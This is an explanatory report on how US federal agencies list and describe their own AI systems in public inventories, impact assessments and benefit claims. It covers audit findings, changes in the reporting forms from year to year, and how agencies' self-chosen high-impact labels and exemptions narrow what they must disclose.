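# How public agencies report the benefits of their own AI, and what that does to oversight

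## What agencies report about their own AI, and to whom

Public agencies use artificial intelligence to answer questions from citizens, sort paperwork, look for fraud and draft documents. The survey behind the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 countries that answered used AI in at least one area of government. (The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, is a body of 38 mostly rich countries.) Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the agencies that run them. A self-report is a statement an agency makes about its own AI with no outside verification built in.

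Agencies report on their own AI in three main ways. An AI use-case inventory, which many countries call a register, is a structured and usually public list with one entry for each of an agency's AI uses. An impact assessment is a longer document about a single system, covering its purpose, expected benefit, data, possible harms and safeguards. A benefit claim is any statement of what the AI achieves, whether in time, money, accuracy or service.

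Few governments require their agencies even to list their AI systems. In the OECD survey, only Australia, Canada and Estonia had a central repository to which agencies must contribute, and ten more countries had one with optional contributions. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, and neither Germany nor the United States took part, so it misses a US mandate that dates from 2020. Japan has since told each ministry to compile a list of its AI systems and report it regularly. Adding the United States and Japan brings the total to five. A central repository may not be public, and only six of the 36 countries had a register open to the public.

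### One tool, three records

In an invented example, a US agency that pays disability benefits buys a tool that reads each new application and sorts it into a fast queue or a queue for closer examination. The agency's programme office, which handles applications, runs the tool. The agency classes it as high-impact AI, the US category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

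Once a year, the agency must list the tool in its inventory, using a form from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the AI rules for US agencies. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has 23 general fields, plus nine for high-impact systems in full use. The agency names the tool and its vendor, gives the date it went live, and describes its outputs and the data behind it. One free-text field covers the "expected benefits and positive outcomes", where the agency might write that the tool will shorten waiting times and free staff for difficult cases. Seven of the nine extra questions are multiple choice, including whether the agency tested the tool before launch, whether it completed an impact assessment and whether applicants can appeal. The form has no field for a measured result, a running cost or an error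 rate.

The impact assessment has to exist before the tool goes live. Its minimum contents are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the current governing memo, M-25-21 for short. For the sorting tool, the agency would have to:

- state the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process, and support them with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis";
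- describe the data and its fitness for the purpose;
- set out the possible effects on privacy and civil rights;
- schedule reassessments;
- summarise direct costs and expected savings, "if any";
- include the comments of a reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the tool;
- obtain the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The "or" in the first item lets an agency meet the requirement without giving any numbers. The savings are also a forecast, since the agency writes the document before the tool has sorted any live applications.

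Agencies have no standard form for reporting benefits. A year after launch, an agency's leaders might tell a congressional hearing that a tool saves 40,000 staff hours a year, then use the same number in a budget request and a press release. The OECD repeats real claims of this sort without explaining how the figures were measured. It credits a Korean system that helps officials draft procurement documents with a 70% cut in preparation time, and an Icelandic chatbot with handling 90% of citizens' correspondence. Only 10 of the 36 countries reported any study measuring the impact of an AI use in government, while half said they base adoption decisions on evidence of potential efficiency or savings, and the OECD itself asks what that evidence is.

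### From the programme office outwards

Only the programme office has all the facts about the sorting tool. Its staff watch the queues, deal with the vendor and hear the complaints, and they would normally draft the tool's inventory entry. The chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency must designate, maintains the full inventory. For 2025, the agency had to submit it to OMB by December 22 and post a public, machine-readable version on its website by January 28, 2026. OMB also releases a combined list for the whole government. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, most research and journalism on the subject has relied on that list.

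OMB reviews what it receives, but the review it describes covers its "required data fields", which seems to be a check that the agency has filled in the form. To find out whether the tool shortens anyone's wait, OMB would need the programme office's own records.

Agencies share the impact assessment much less widely than the entry. M-25-21 requires them to document the assessment but not to publish it, though OMB can ask for it. The public sees a multiple-choice answer on whether an assessment exists and a free-text field on potential impacts. If an agency's chief AI officer waives a required safeguard for one system, the agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons.

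By statute, agencies' inventories go to other agencies and the public rather than directly to Congress. The statute also requires OMB to brief three named congressional committees, but on contract safeguards and a set of pilot projects, not the inventories. A legislator who wants to know about the sorting tool can read the public file, question the agency or turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2023 GAO reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 agencies to add missing information and align their data with the guidance. GAO's access has limits, however, and OMB officials declined to meet its auditors for the review that became *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each large agency also has an inspector general, whose office conducts audits and investigations and must by law report to both Congress and the agency.

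Madison Alder, who covers government technology for the trade outlet FedScoop, tracked the release of the 2025 inventories and at first found only a handful, including those of the Office of Personnel Management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. FedScoop had independently obtained OMB's reporting instructions.

### The US rules since 2020

The requirement began with *Executive Order 13960*, which Donald Trump signed on December 3, 2020. It told civilian agencies to prepare a yearly inventory of their non-classified, non-sensitive AI uses, and to share it with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it and with the public within 120. The order also required agencies to check their own systems against its principles, such as accuracy and traceability, and to fix or retire any that fell short.

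Congress made the inventory a statutory duty on December 23, 2022. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) directs OMB to require an inventory from the head of each agency, except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The duty runs for five years from a start date no later than 60 days after enactment, so it lapses around February 2028 unless Congress renews it. The inventory section requires a list of current and planned uses but does not mention expected benefits, risk labels or impact assessments. It leaves the manner of publication to OMB, which decides what an entry contains and can change it without a vote in Congress.

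Federal rules on agencies' use of AI have changed twice in quick succession. President Biden issued his own executive order on AI in October 2023, and OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. The memo introduced chief AI officers and risk-management requirements alongside the annual inventory, and it required agencies to mark the uses that affected people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a new order that month led to a revision of the memos. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025.

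Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new guidance as similar to the old. The chief AI officers and inventories stayed, while "high-impact" replaced the earlier risk categories. But the emphasis changed, and OMB now tells agencies to lessen "the burden of bureaucratic restrictions" and to name a chief AI officer who will "champion" the agency's AI goals. A lapse in government funding delayed the first reporting round under the new memo, as FedScoop reported, but 41 agencies eventually listed more than 3,600 uses. The White House list of OMB memos, which runs to late June 2026, still includes M-25-21 and shows no successor.

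### What the reporting is for

Officials have given several sensible reasons for collecting all this. Trump's 2020 order said that the adoption of AI "will depend significantly on public trust", and had agencies share their inventories with each other so that those with similar uses could coordinate. For example, another agency with a backlog of applications could find the sorting tool on the list and borrow it. Congress also encouraged OMB to set up an online directory for the public and for companies that want government business. Under M-25-21, agencies are also to share code, models and performance assessments for reuse, so that taxpayers do not pay twice for the same thing. In a White House (2025) statement on the new memos, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer promised efficient spending and more public trust.

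The Federation of American Scientists, a nongovernmental policy research group, calls the inventories a crucial tool for public trust and innovation. The OECD's reasons for keeping a central repository include oversight and risk monitoring.

How accurate an entry must be depends on its purpose. A rough entry is enough for coordination and reuse, because an interested agency can call the programme office and watch the tool work before copying it. Entries meant to support trust and oversight must be more accurate, because their readers have no such way to check them. A disability applicant cannot inspect the queues, and a committee aide reading the public file sees only what the agency chose to include.

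### Why the reporter has an interest in the answer

The programme office is probably the only one in a position to notice if the sorting tool sends handwritten applications to the slow queue far more often than typed ones. But it has reasons not to report the problem. OMB requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that does not comply with the minimum safeguards, unless the chief AI officer has granted a waiver, so an office that admits to a gap may lose its tool and the money for it. It will also embarrass superiors who have already praised the tool in public. Self-reporting therefore involves a conflict of interest, because the office that knows most about the system is also harmed by reporting its problems.

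Officials further up the reporting chain also have mixed duties. Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer both promotes AI adoption and maintains the inventory, oversees compliance and grants waivers. OMB receives the reports and also tells agencies to adopt AI faster.

In two footnotes to the memo, OMB encourages agencies to let the officials who are accountable for the "mission outcome" of an AI use assess and accept its risks. These officials understand the work and will have to answer for it if the tool fails, while an outsider might need months to learn as much about just one of the thousands of systems. But the case for this arrangement is strongest when failures are obvious, such as an outage that stops all applications. A wrongly sorted application looks from outside like any other slow one, and the accountable official has little reason to look for it.

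OMB requires that the internal reviewer's comments reach the official who signs for the risk, but its memo does not give the reviewer a veto. OMB also bars agencies from leaving an entry out of the public inventory to conceal inefficiency, legal violations or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. OMB can enforce this ban because it also receives the entries that the public does not see, but the ban does not cover how agencies word the entries they publish.

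The conflict probably matters more in some fields than in others. An agency has nothing to gain by misstating the vendor's name. OMB lets agencies extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI, so the disability agency could truthfully answer yes to the appeals question even if no applicant knew that a tool had sorted the application. The expected-benefits field is the easiest to fill favourably, because a hopeful sentence takes little effort to write and later results cannot strictly make a stated expectation false.

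Bad entries come from confusion as well as self-interest. Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. Readers of the public file cannot tell whether an office left a field blank because it was confused or because the answer was awkward.

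## How a system gets into an AI inventory, or is left out

An entry with a blank field at least shows that the system exists, but many systems are never listed. Before the disability agency's sorting tool can appear in OMB's combined list, someone at the agency has to decide that it is AI and that no exemption covers it. The programme office then has to fill in the form, senior officials have to clear the agency's list, and OMB has to merge that list with other agencies' lists. Some uses are left out at each step, and some entries are included that should not be.

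GAO's December 2023 audit examined AI reporting by 23 civilian agencies for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies listed 1,241 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation, and three reported none. GAO compared each entry with the required fields, ran electronic tests for obvious errors and collected written answers from officials. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or inaccuracies, and two listed things that the agencies later decided were not AI. The other five, from the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Justice and Education, had 19 entries in total.

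GAO's method could find faults in the entries that agencies had submitted, but not the AI they had left out. GAO found no faults in the Department of Justice's inventory, which had four entries. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the department listed more than 300 for 2025. Many of those tools are surely new, but the earlier list was probably very incomplete.

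### Deciding whether a tool is AI

OMB tells agencies to use the definition of AI in a 2018 defence law, which covers, among other things, systems that learn from data. Its governing memo leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. So the sorting tool counts if it learned its categories from past applications, but not if it works through a checklist. Staff may see no difference on the screen and have to ask the vendor. OMB tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford review of agencies' plans for following OMB's rules, cites the Treasury's complaint that definitions of AI "continue to change".

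Agencies have both left AI systems out of their inventories and listed systems that are not AI. State Department officials told GAO that they had removed 15 entries because they were not AI. In February 2024 GAO reported on the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory had two entries for this use, and officials said that one was not AI. The department reviewed new entries before adding them, but it did not check whether they were AI. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but the rest of the inventory went through the same review process. In October 2024 the department issued guidance that makes an inventory manager in each of its components responsible for accuracy.

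The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, made the opposite mistake by failing to report a system that qualified as AI. SBA was using a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans by 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The tool used existing warning flags to rank loans for human review, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet. SBA had mentioned its use of AI in press releases, yet its officials told GAO that they had "never had any AI use cases". Machine learning is the clearest case the definition covers.

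Agencies also cannot list software they do not know their staff are using. In 2021 GAO found that 20 federal agencies with law-enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems, and that most did not track which outside systems their staff used. It told 13 of them to start, and ten had done so by November 2023.

### Deciding whether it is exempt

Defence and intelligence agencies are exempt from filing AI inventories, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. For a July 2025 review of generative AI, GAO selected 12 agencies but could analyse only 11 inventories, because the Department of Defense does not file one. Defense has worked on an inventory for its own purposes, but GAO reported in 2022 that the department had no high-level plan for fixing the inventory's gaps.

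The exemption for research has caused more confusion. An agency may leave out AI that it uses for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to build an application for the agency, the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals, or the agency has approved moving the AI into operations.

NASA's inventory totals have changed sharply with the reading of the rule on research and development. The agency submitted 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, the most of any agency GAO reviewed, then reported 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. NASA and Department of Energy officials told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance had clarified the definition of research and development. When NASA's total rose in 2025, a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use of AI had not changed in any major way. The agency had added previously unreported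 research uses, partly in response to changed requirements.

GAO treated research entries in the 2022 inventories as errors and found 277 of them at nine agencies, including NASA. Officials at the US Agency for International Development attributed theirs to a staff oversight, while the State Department had expected its research projects to move into use eventually.

### Filling in the form

OMB defines a use as a "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI. This leaves agencies to decide how many uses to report for each system. The disability agency could enter its sorting tool once, or once for every regional office that runs it. Two Justice Department bureaus each listed Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a commercial records-search product, so it counts as two uses.

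Some early errors came from the form itself. In the 2022 inventories, 346 entries had no stage of development. Another 151 had a stage that was not a permitted option, such as "FDA approved", which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) entered. VA officials said that none of the options fitted their systems and that the form had no "other" option.

Agencies no longer report the largest group of uses on the main form. For 2025, OMB listed 20 common tasks that staff do with off-the-shelf commercial products, including drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and sorting email. An agency reports once, for the whole organisation, whether it uses AI for each task. It must still make a full entry for any use it considers high-impact.

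*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2024 and 2025 reporting arrangements. In 2024, agencies had to state whether each entry was a listed commercial task, and 39.0% of agencies reported using commercial products to summarise long reports. In 2025, when agencies only had to tick a box once, the share was 86.7%. Adoption grew in that year, but ticking a box is also much easier than making an entry for every use. The 2025 file names products, and 37 of the 45 agencies in it named Microsoft Copilot, but it does not record what data staff give Copilot or who checks the results.

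OMB's reason for the change is that individual reporting of every commercial tool would be "impracticable", which is reasonable, since thousands of near-identical rows about the same chatbot would be of little use to readers. But these are the tools with the most users. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. If one of those agencies claims that Copilot saves each employee an hour a week, the inventory has no entry to compare the claim with. Agencies can report more than OMB requires, and the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* estimates the number of licences for each category of commercial use, which at least indicates scale.

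### Clearing the list inside the agency

Many agencies have not explained how they make sure their AI inventories are complete. Wang and colleagues scored the 42 plans that agencies had published by October 2024. Thirty-one plans described a process for collecting uses from across the agency, but only 23 explained how the inventory would cover all uses, and 21 explained how the agency would keep existing entries up to date. Only 15 had a procedure for collecting uses that might qualify for an exclusion. Without one, there may be no record of what an office left out or why. The review did not test whether any agency carried out its plan.

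An agency can also report a use to OMB without making it public. Of the 1,241 uses in GAO's audit, agencies made 888 public. The Department of Energy published none of its 117, and the State Department published 10 of its 71. GAO counted a use as undisclosed if the agency left the question about release blank, so some of the other 353 may be unpublished because of an incomplete form rather than a decision to withhold them. Under the tighter rules now in place, an agency that cannot release certain details must still publish the rest of the entry.

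SBA officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that they had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's 2023 audit recorded the agency's total as zero. In 2024 SBA compiled an internal inventory of 21 uses but did not publish it. Officials later said that by March 2025 the agency had paused or shut down each of these uses or had never deployed it. That would not have exempted these uses from reporting, since the rules cover pilots, planned uses and recent retirements.

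SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reported that it contained seven uses, all at an early stage. Officials could not tell GAO why the earlier inventories had never appeared, citing missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. GAO's May 2026 report recommended written procedures and clear roles, and SBA agreed. The episode looks more like neglect than concealment, but either way, for four years a reader of the public record would have concluded that SBA used no AI.

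### Merging the files

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that OMB builds its combined list from the inventories agencies post publicly. Anything an agency withholds from its website is therefore missing from the combined list too, even though OMB has a copy.

The resulting totals can differ a good deal. FedScoop's *Agency AI inventories not comprehensive, accurate, GAO reports* pointed out that the combined spreadsheet held a little over 700 uses in late 2023, while GAO had counted 888 public uses and about 1,200 in all. NASA had 375 public uses by GAO's count and 33 in the spreadsheet. GAO used an earlier round of reporting, so the totals do not cover quite the same uses, and NASA's trouble with research probably explains much of its gap.

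The reported increase from 2024 to 2025 depends on which count of 2024 entries is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave it as 105%, starting from 1,757 entries. FedScoop gave it as nearly 70%, which fits the 2,133 entries now in OMB's 2024 file. The count of 1,757 probably comes from an early version of that file, before late additions.

Merging entries also makes systems harder to track from one year to the next. OMB's form includes an identifier that should stay with a system even if its name changes, but OMB allows agencies to delete that column from their public files. Agencies must list a system once after retiring it and can then drop it. If the sorting tool disappeared from the list, an outsider could not easily tell whether the agency had shut it down, renamed it, merged it into another entry or forgotten it.

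### Matching entries across three years

Das and colleagues tried to trace systems from year to year by looking for entries that described the same system in OMB's combined files for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The title of their paper refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript that has been scraped and written over but still shows traces of the old text.

| Release | Entries | Fields | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
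| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Present, in a format that includes the year |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | None in the public file |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | New format, missing from 704 entries |

(The 36 fields for 2025 are the 32 on OMB's form, three of them split in two, plus one for explaining a risk label. Eleven of the 62 in 2024 were boxes for explaining an answer such as "other" or "no".)

Not a single match came from the identifiers. The researchers first linked entries from the same agency whose titles were identical or nearly so, using the bureau to separate entries with the same title. They then scored the remaining pairs from 0 to 1 for similarity:

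score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score. The first author reviewed the pairs that scored at least 0.48 and met further conditions on the title and description. Among the close calls, the reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, with a score of 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

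The researchers found 254 links between 2023 and 2024, and 1,332 between 2024 and 2025. They could follow only 150 systems through all three releases, about a fifth of the entries in the first. They did not assume that unlinked entries were new or discontinued, since a system that had changed its name and description would also go unmatched. For the same reason, the linked systems probably have the most stable records, and nobody knows how much has changed in the rest.

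### Questions that came and went

OMB rewrote the inventory questions for each release, so benefit claims can't be compared consistently across years. The 2023 file had only a general summary. OMB first asked explicitly about expected benefits in 2024, in the same question as the system's purpose, and gave benefits their own field in 2025. Das and colleagues searched 2,821 answers to the 2025 benefits question for keywords. About 45% mentioned efficiency in some form, 15% mentioned accuracy or consistency, and 0.5% (13 answers) mentioned fairness or equity.

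When the benefits field appeared, OMB removed several questions that would have helped readers judge the answers in it. In 2024, agencies had to say whether documentation such as performance metrics was available for review inside the agency. Only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation, 31.9% reported limited documentation, and 16.3% reported none. The 2025 release does not include this question, so readers can see what benefit an agency expects but not whether it has recorded any measurements.

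OMB also dropped the question of whether a system could act without direct human involvement, to which more than 60% had answered no. It removed three other questions, about whether people who deal with the AI are notified, whether its performance differs between demographic groups, and whether people can opt out in favour of a human.

The researchers emphasize the loss of four questions about computing resources. They argue that an agency can now claim that AI relieves a staff shortage without accounting for what the AI requires. The argument is sound in principle, but the old questions were poorly suited to getting that information. OMB used them to ask about such things as how long a project had waited for developer tools and whether staff could request computing power through a central process, but did not ask for a cost.

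Some of the changes were improvements. OMB added questions on staff training and on fail-safes for high-impact systems, and the shorter form seems to have been easier to complete. Among entries that had to say whether the agency built or bought the system, blank answers fell from about one in five to under 3%. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025, after OMB replaced a free-text box with a fixed list. However, the answers became vaguer, and an agency that might once have written "convolutional neural network" now picks "computer vision".

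### Answers that two departments rewrote

To see whether agencies' answers had changed, Das and colleagues compared only linked systems that had to answer a given question in both 2024 and 2025. Otherwise, a change in the rules would have looked like a change in an agency's openness. Agencies label the risk of their own systems, and that label determines which safeguard questions apply, so only 26 systems had to report on impact assessments in both years. About 500 could be compared on more general questions.

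| Question | Systems compared | Answers gained | Gained at Justice | Answers lost | Lost at VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have a security approval? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Justice left the questions on personal information and security approval blank in 2024 and answered them in 2025. VA did roughly the reverse. The combined figures suggest a modest improvement in reporting across government, but they mostly reflect how these two departments filled in their forms. A legislator would be wrong to conclude from the fewer blanks in the 2025 file that agencies in general had become more open.

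In 2025, VA stopped publishing some details about its AI systems. In 2024, for example, it had reported that a system called the Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and social history, and that race or ethnicity was one of the model's features. In 2025 it left the questions about that system's data, demographic features and personal information blank. Neither entry indicates that the system had changed. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA might be taking the same care as before and publishing less about it, but that the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence".

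Other answers stayed in the inventory but changed. The Department of the Interior first reported that most of its systems had a security approval, then that most did not, and 52 of its linked systems switched from yes to no. The approvals may have changed, or somebody may have read the question differently. In 2024 VA compared Nediser, a tool that drafts radiology reports, to a trainee radiologist whose drafts a senior colleague reviews. A year later it wrote only that the tool always needs a "human in the loop", which is less specific about who checks the drafts. Each release replaces the one before it without a note of what changed, so a reader has to find the old file and compare the two.

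### What a rise in entries shows

Reports have interpreted the growth in inventory entries differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) called the 2024 increase "a major leap in government transparency". GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* says that federal agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, citing the council of agencies' chief information officers. It also shows that SBA had 21 uses on its internal list in 2024 and had published none of them.

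FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at Brookings, whether the 2025 increase came from better reporting or from new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she said. The combined file grew by 1,478 entries between 2024 and 2025. NASA accounted for 407 of them, though it said its use of AI had not changed much. The Energy Department, whose entry count had also swung in earlier years after changes in how it classified research, added roughly 260. Together the two agencies accounted for about 45% of the increase. The remaining 800 or so entries are a better guide to growth in AI use at other agencies, but they also mix new systems with old ones that had not been listed before.

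The count also doesn't rise when an agency gives a chatbot to 10,000 more employees, because the chatbot is in the commercial file. OMB's form has no field for the number of users or cases, so a tool that three analysts use counts the same as one that screens every applicant for a benefit.

Many entries describe systems that nobody is using. The total includes plans, pilots and retired systems, and about 9% of the 2025 entries were retired. Of the 543 linked systems that were still in development or acquisition in 2024, agencies had retired 128 by 2025 and fully deployed only 75. Across all 1,332 linked systems, the number in full use barely changed, from 584 to 579. The government's use of AI may still have grown, because a system that was new in 2025 could not have a match in 2024. Any growth is almost entirely among the 2,279 entries for 2025 with no known predecessor, where an outsider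 cannot tell a new system from a renamed or newly reported one.

The best evidence of real growth is GAO's count of generative AI uses in the 11 inventories, which rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. GAO identified these uses for its 2025 review and asked the agencies to confirm them, which all but VA did in time. The increase is too large for reporting changes to explain easily, especially as NASA and Energy were cutting their lists in the same year. Even so, more than half of the 282 were still at the idea, purchase or development stage.

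## How an agency's own risk label decides what it must disclose

The safeguard questions on OMB's inventory form, which cover topics such as testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals, apply only to systems that an agency has labelled high-impact and put into full use. The agency chooses the label itself. If the disability agency doesn't label its sorting tool high-impact, for example, the public file won't show whether applicants may appeal.

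Few entries meet both conditions. According to figures from Das and colleagues, about 227 entries in the 2025 file, or 6%, were high-impact and in full use. Many of the rest are plans, pilots or harmless office tools. Software that sorts email, for example, doesn't need an appeals process. The label matters most for tools near the boundary of the high-impact category.

### The test and its exemptions

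OMB classes AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The protected interests include civil rights, privacy, health, infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs and critical government services. OMB does not define "principal basis", so agencies have to work out for themselves how much weight an output must carry before it counts. The word "a" means that a decision can have more than one principal basis, and OMB says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being a principal basis for the decision.

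OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 listed fields, including police risk assessments, biometric identification, medical diagnosis, immigration screening, benefit decisions, fraud detection in government services, and hiring. An agency can exempt such a use by labelling it presumed high-impact but not high-impact. To do so, an official must send the chief AI officer written documentation, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

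However, the presumption applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the listed fields, and that condition is already half of the definition. An agency that thinks its tool is not a principal basis could therefore conclude that the presumption never applied, and write nothing.

Agencies can also avoid a safeguard by running the system as a pilot or by granting a waiver.

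| Route | What the agency must do | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Label the use not high-impact | Nothing more, outside the presumed fields | The label |
| Label it presumed but not high-impact | Send written documentation to the chief AI officer | The label and a summary of the reasons |
| Run it as a pilot | Limit its scale and duration, get the chief AI officer's certification, and let people opt out where possible | The stage of development |
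| Waive a safeguard | Have the chief AI officer assess the specific risk, report to OMB within 30 days and recertify every year | A summary of the reasons |

Agencies have hardly used waivers, which require the most work. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans covered in FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) contained a confirmed waiver. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had one, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had labelled that tool not high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver.

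Some agencies no longer leave the choice of label entirely to the programme office. The Department of Energy set up a working group that wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. The Department of Transportation has a committee that advises its chief AI officer on AI's effects on rights and safety. These arrangements probably catch careless labels, but everyone involved still works for the agency.

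### Labels that changed between 2024 and 2025

Das and colleagues' linked entries show how risk labels changed when M-25-21 replaced the previous memo. In 2024, agencies labeled each use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. The table leaves out 15 linked systems with no usable 2024 label.

| Label in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed but exempted | Not high-impact | Blank |
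|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

Most systems kept an equivalent label, but 44 of the 272 left the top category. The new definition does not easily explain why, because the old memo also used the "principal basis" test. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", including 14 they had rated as affecting both rights and safety a year earlier. They gave no reason for 18 of the 28, including all of VA's.

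Agencies also moved labels the other way, raising 13 systems from "neither" to "high-impact". Another 44 went from "neither" to "presumed but exempted". This arguably makes agencies more open, since they now acknowledge that the use is in a sensitive field and have to explain the exemption.

The explanations are often thin. In the 2025 file, 109 of the 110 exempted entries give a reason, but they use only 69 different wordings. All 32 of the Justice Department's exempted entries use the same sentence, which begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" and then repeats the rest of the definition. The sentence may be true of all 32 systems, but it gives no details about any of them that a reader could check.

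Other agencies gave reasons specific to the system, but these did not always address the test. Customs and Border Protection exempted a tool that matches travellers' faces at airline check-in because it was "an option for travelers, not a requirement". That is relevant to consent, but not to whether the match decides what happens to those who use the tool. The Department of Energy put off the question in several entries because the system was still in development, which is reasonable if someone returns to it before launch.

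### The same system under different labels

PATTERN is a tool that scores how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend. The 2024 and 2025 inventories each had two entries for it, and both 2024 entries were labelled rights-impacting. In 2025, the Office of Justice Programs, which mainly funds grants and research, labelled it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not. Both 2025 entries describe the output as a recidivism risk score, and OMB's list of fields presumed to be high-impact includes determinations related to recidivism.

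Two offices could use the same score differently, so different labels are not necessarily a mistake. But if the labels followed the effect on prisoners, the Bureau would probably have the higher one. Instead, only the office further from the prisoners has to report on safeguards, once its use is in operation.

In 2024 the Justice Department rated LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search product it uses, as rights-impacting but left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 it described the product's outputs in identical words, changed the label to presumed but exempted, and gave its standard sentence as the reason. Under the new label the department no longer had to answer the question, and the 2025 file does not show that an answer had ever been due.

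VA gave two heart ultrasound products, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, the same risk label in 2024. In 2025 it reported the same output for both but labeled only Vivid iq high-impact. Neither entry explains the difference, which looks more like the result of different people filling in the two forms than an attempt to hide anything.

### Homeland Security and ELITE

The Department of Homeland Security has made the heaviest use of the exemption. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department labelled 51 active uses high-impact, 108 not high-impact and 46 presumed high-impact but exempted in its January 2026 inventory. If the combined file matches that inventory, Homeland Security and Justice account for 78 of the 110 exempted entries across government. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found 35 law-enforcement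 uses with the high-impact label, so the department does not exempt law enforcement as a whole.

The best-known exemption is for ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool from the data company Palantir. Deportation officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use it to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. The department says it exempted the tool because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and are not a principal basis for any decision that significantly affects individuals.

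This follows OMB's instruction to look at the specific output, and an address alone decides nothing. But it determines which home officers visit. If the AI takes an old address from a rap sheet, officers could mistakenly visit the household that lives there now. Whether the address is a principal basis for the visit depends on how often officers confirm it against another record before they go, and the department did not address this in its stated reason. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the labelling "jarring to see". Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called OMB's test "a pretty high definitional bar".

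ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. The department labelled it high-impact, so its entry has to cover safeguards. According to the entry, ICE began using the app in May 2025 and by January 2026 had neither finished an impact assessment nor set up an appeal process. ELITE may or may not have similar gaps. An agency that applies the stricter label can therefore look worse in the public file than one that claims an exemption, which discourages honest labelling.

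The problem predates the current memo. Early in 2025, Just Security, a law and policy website, criticised Homeland Security's previous inventory for labelling systems that clearly affected people's rights as not rights- or safety-impacting.

### Relabelling around the April 2026 deadline

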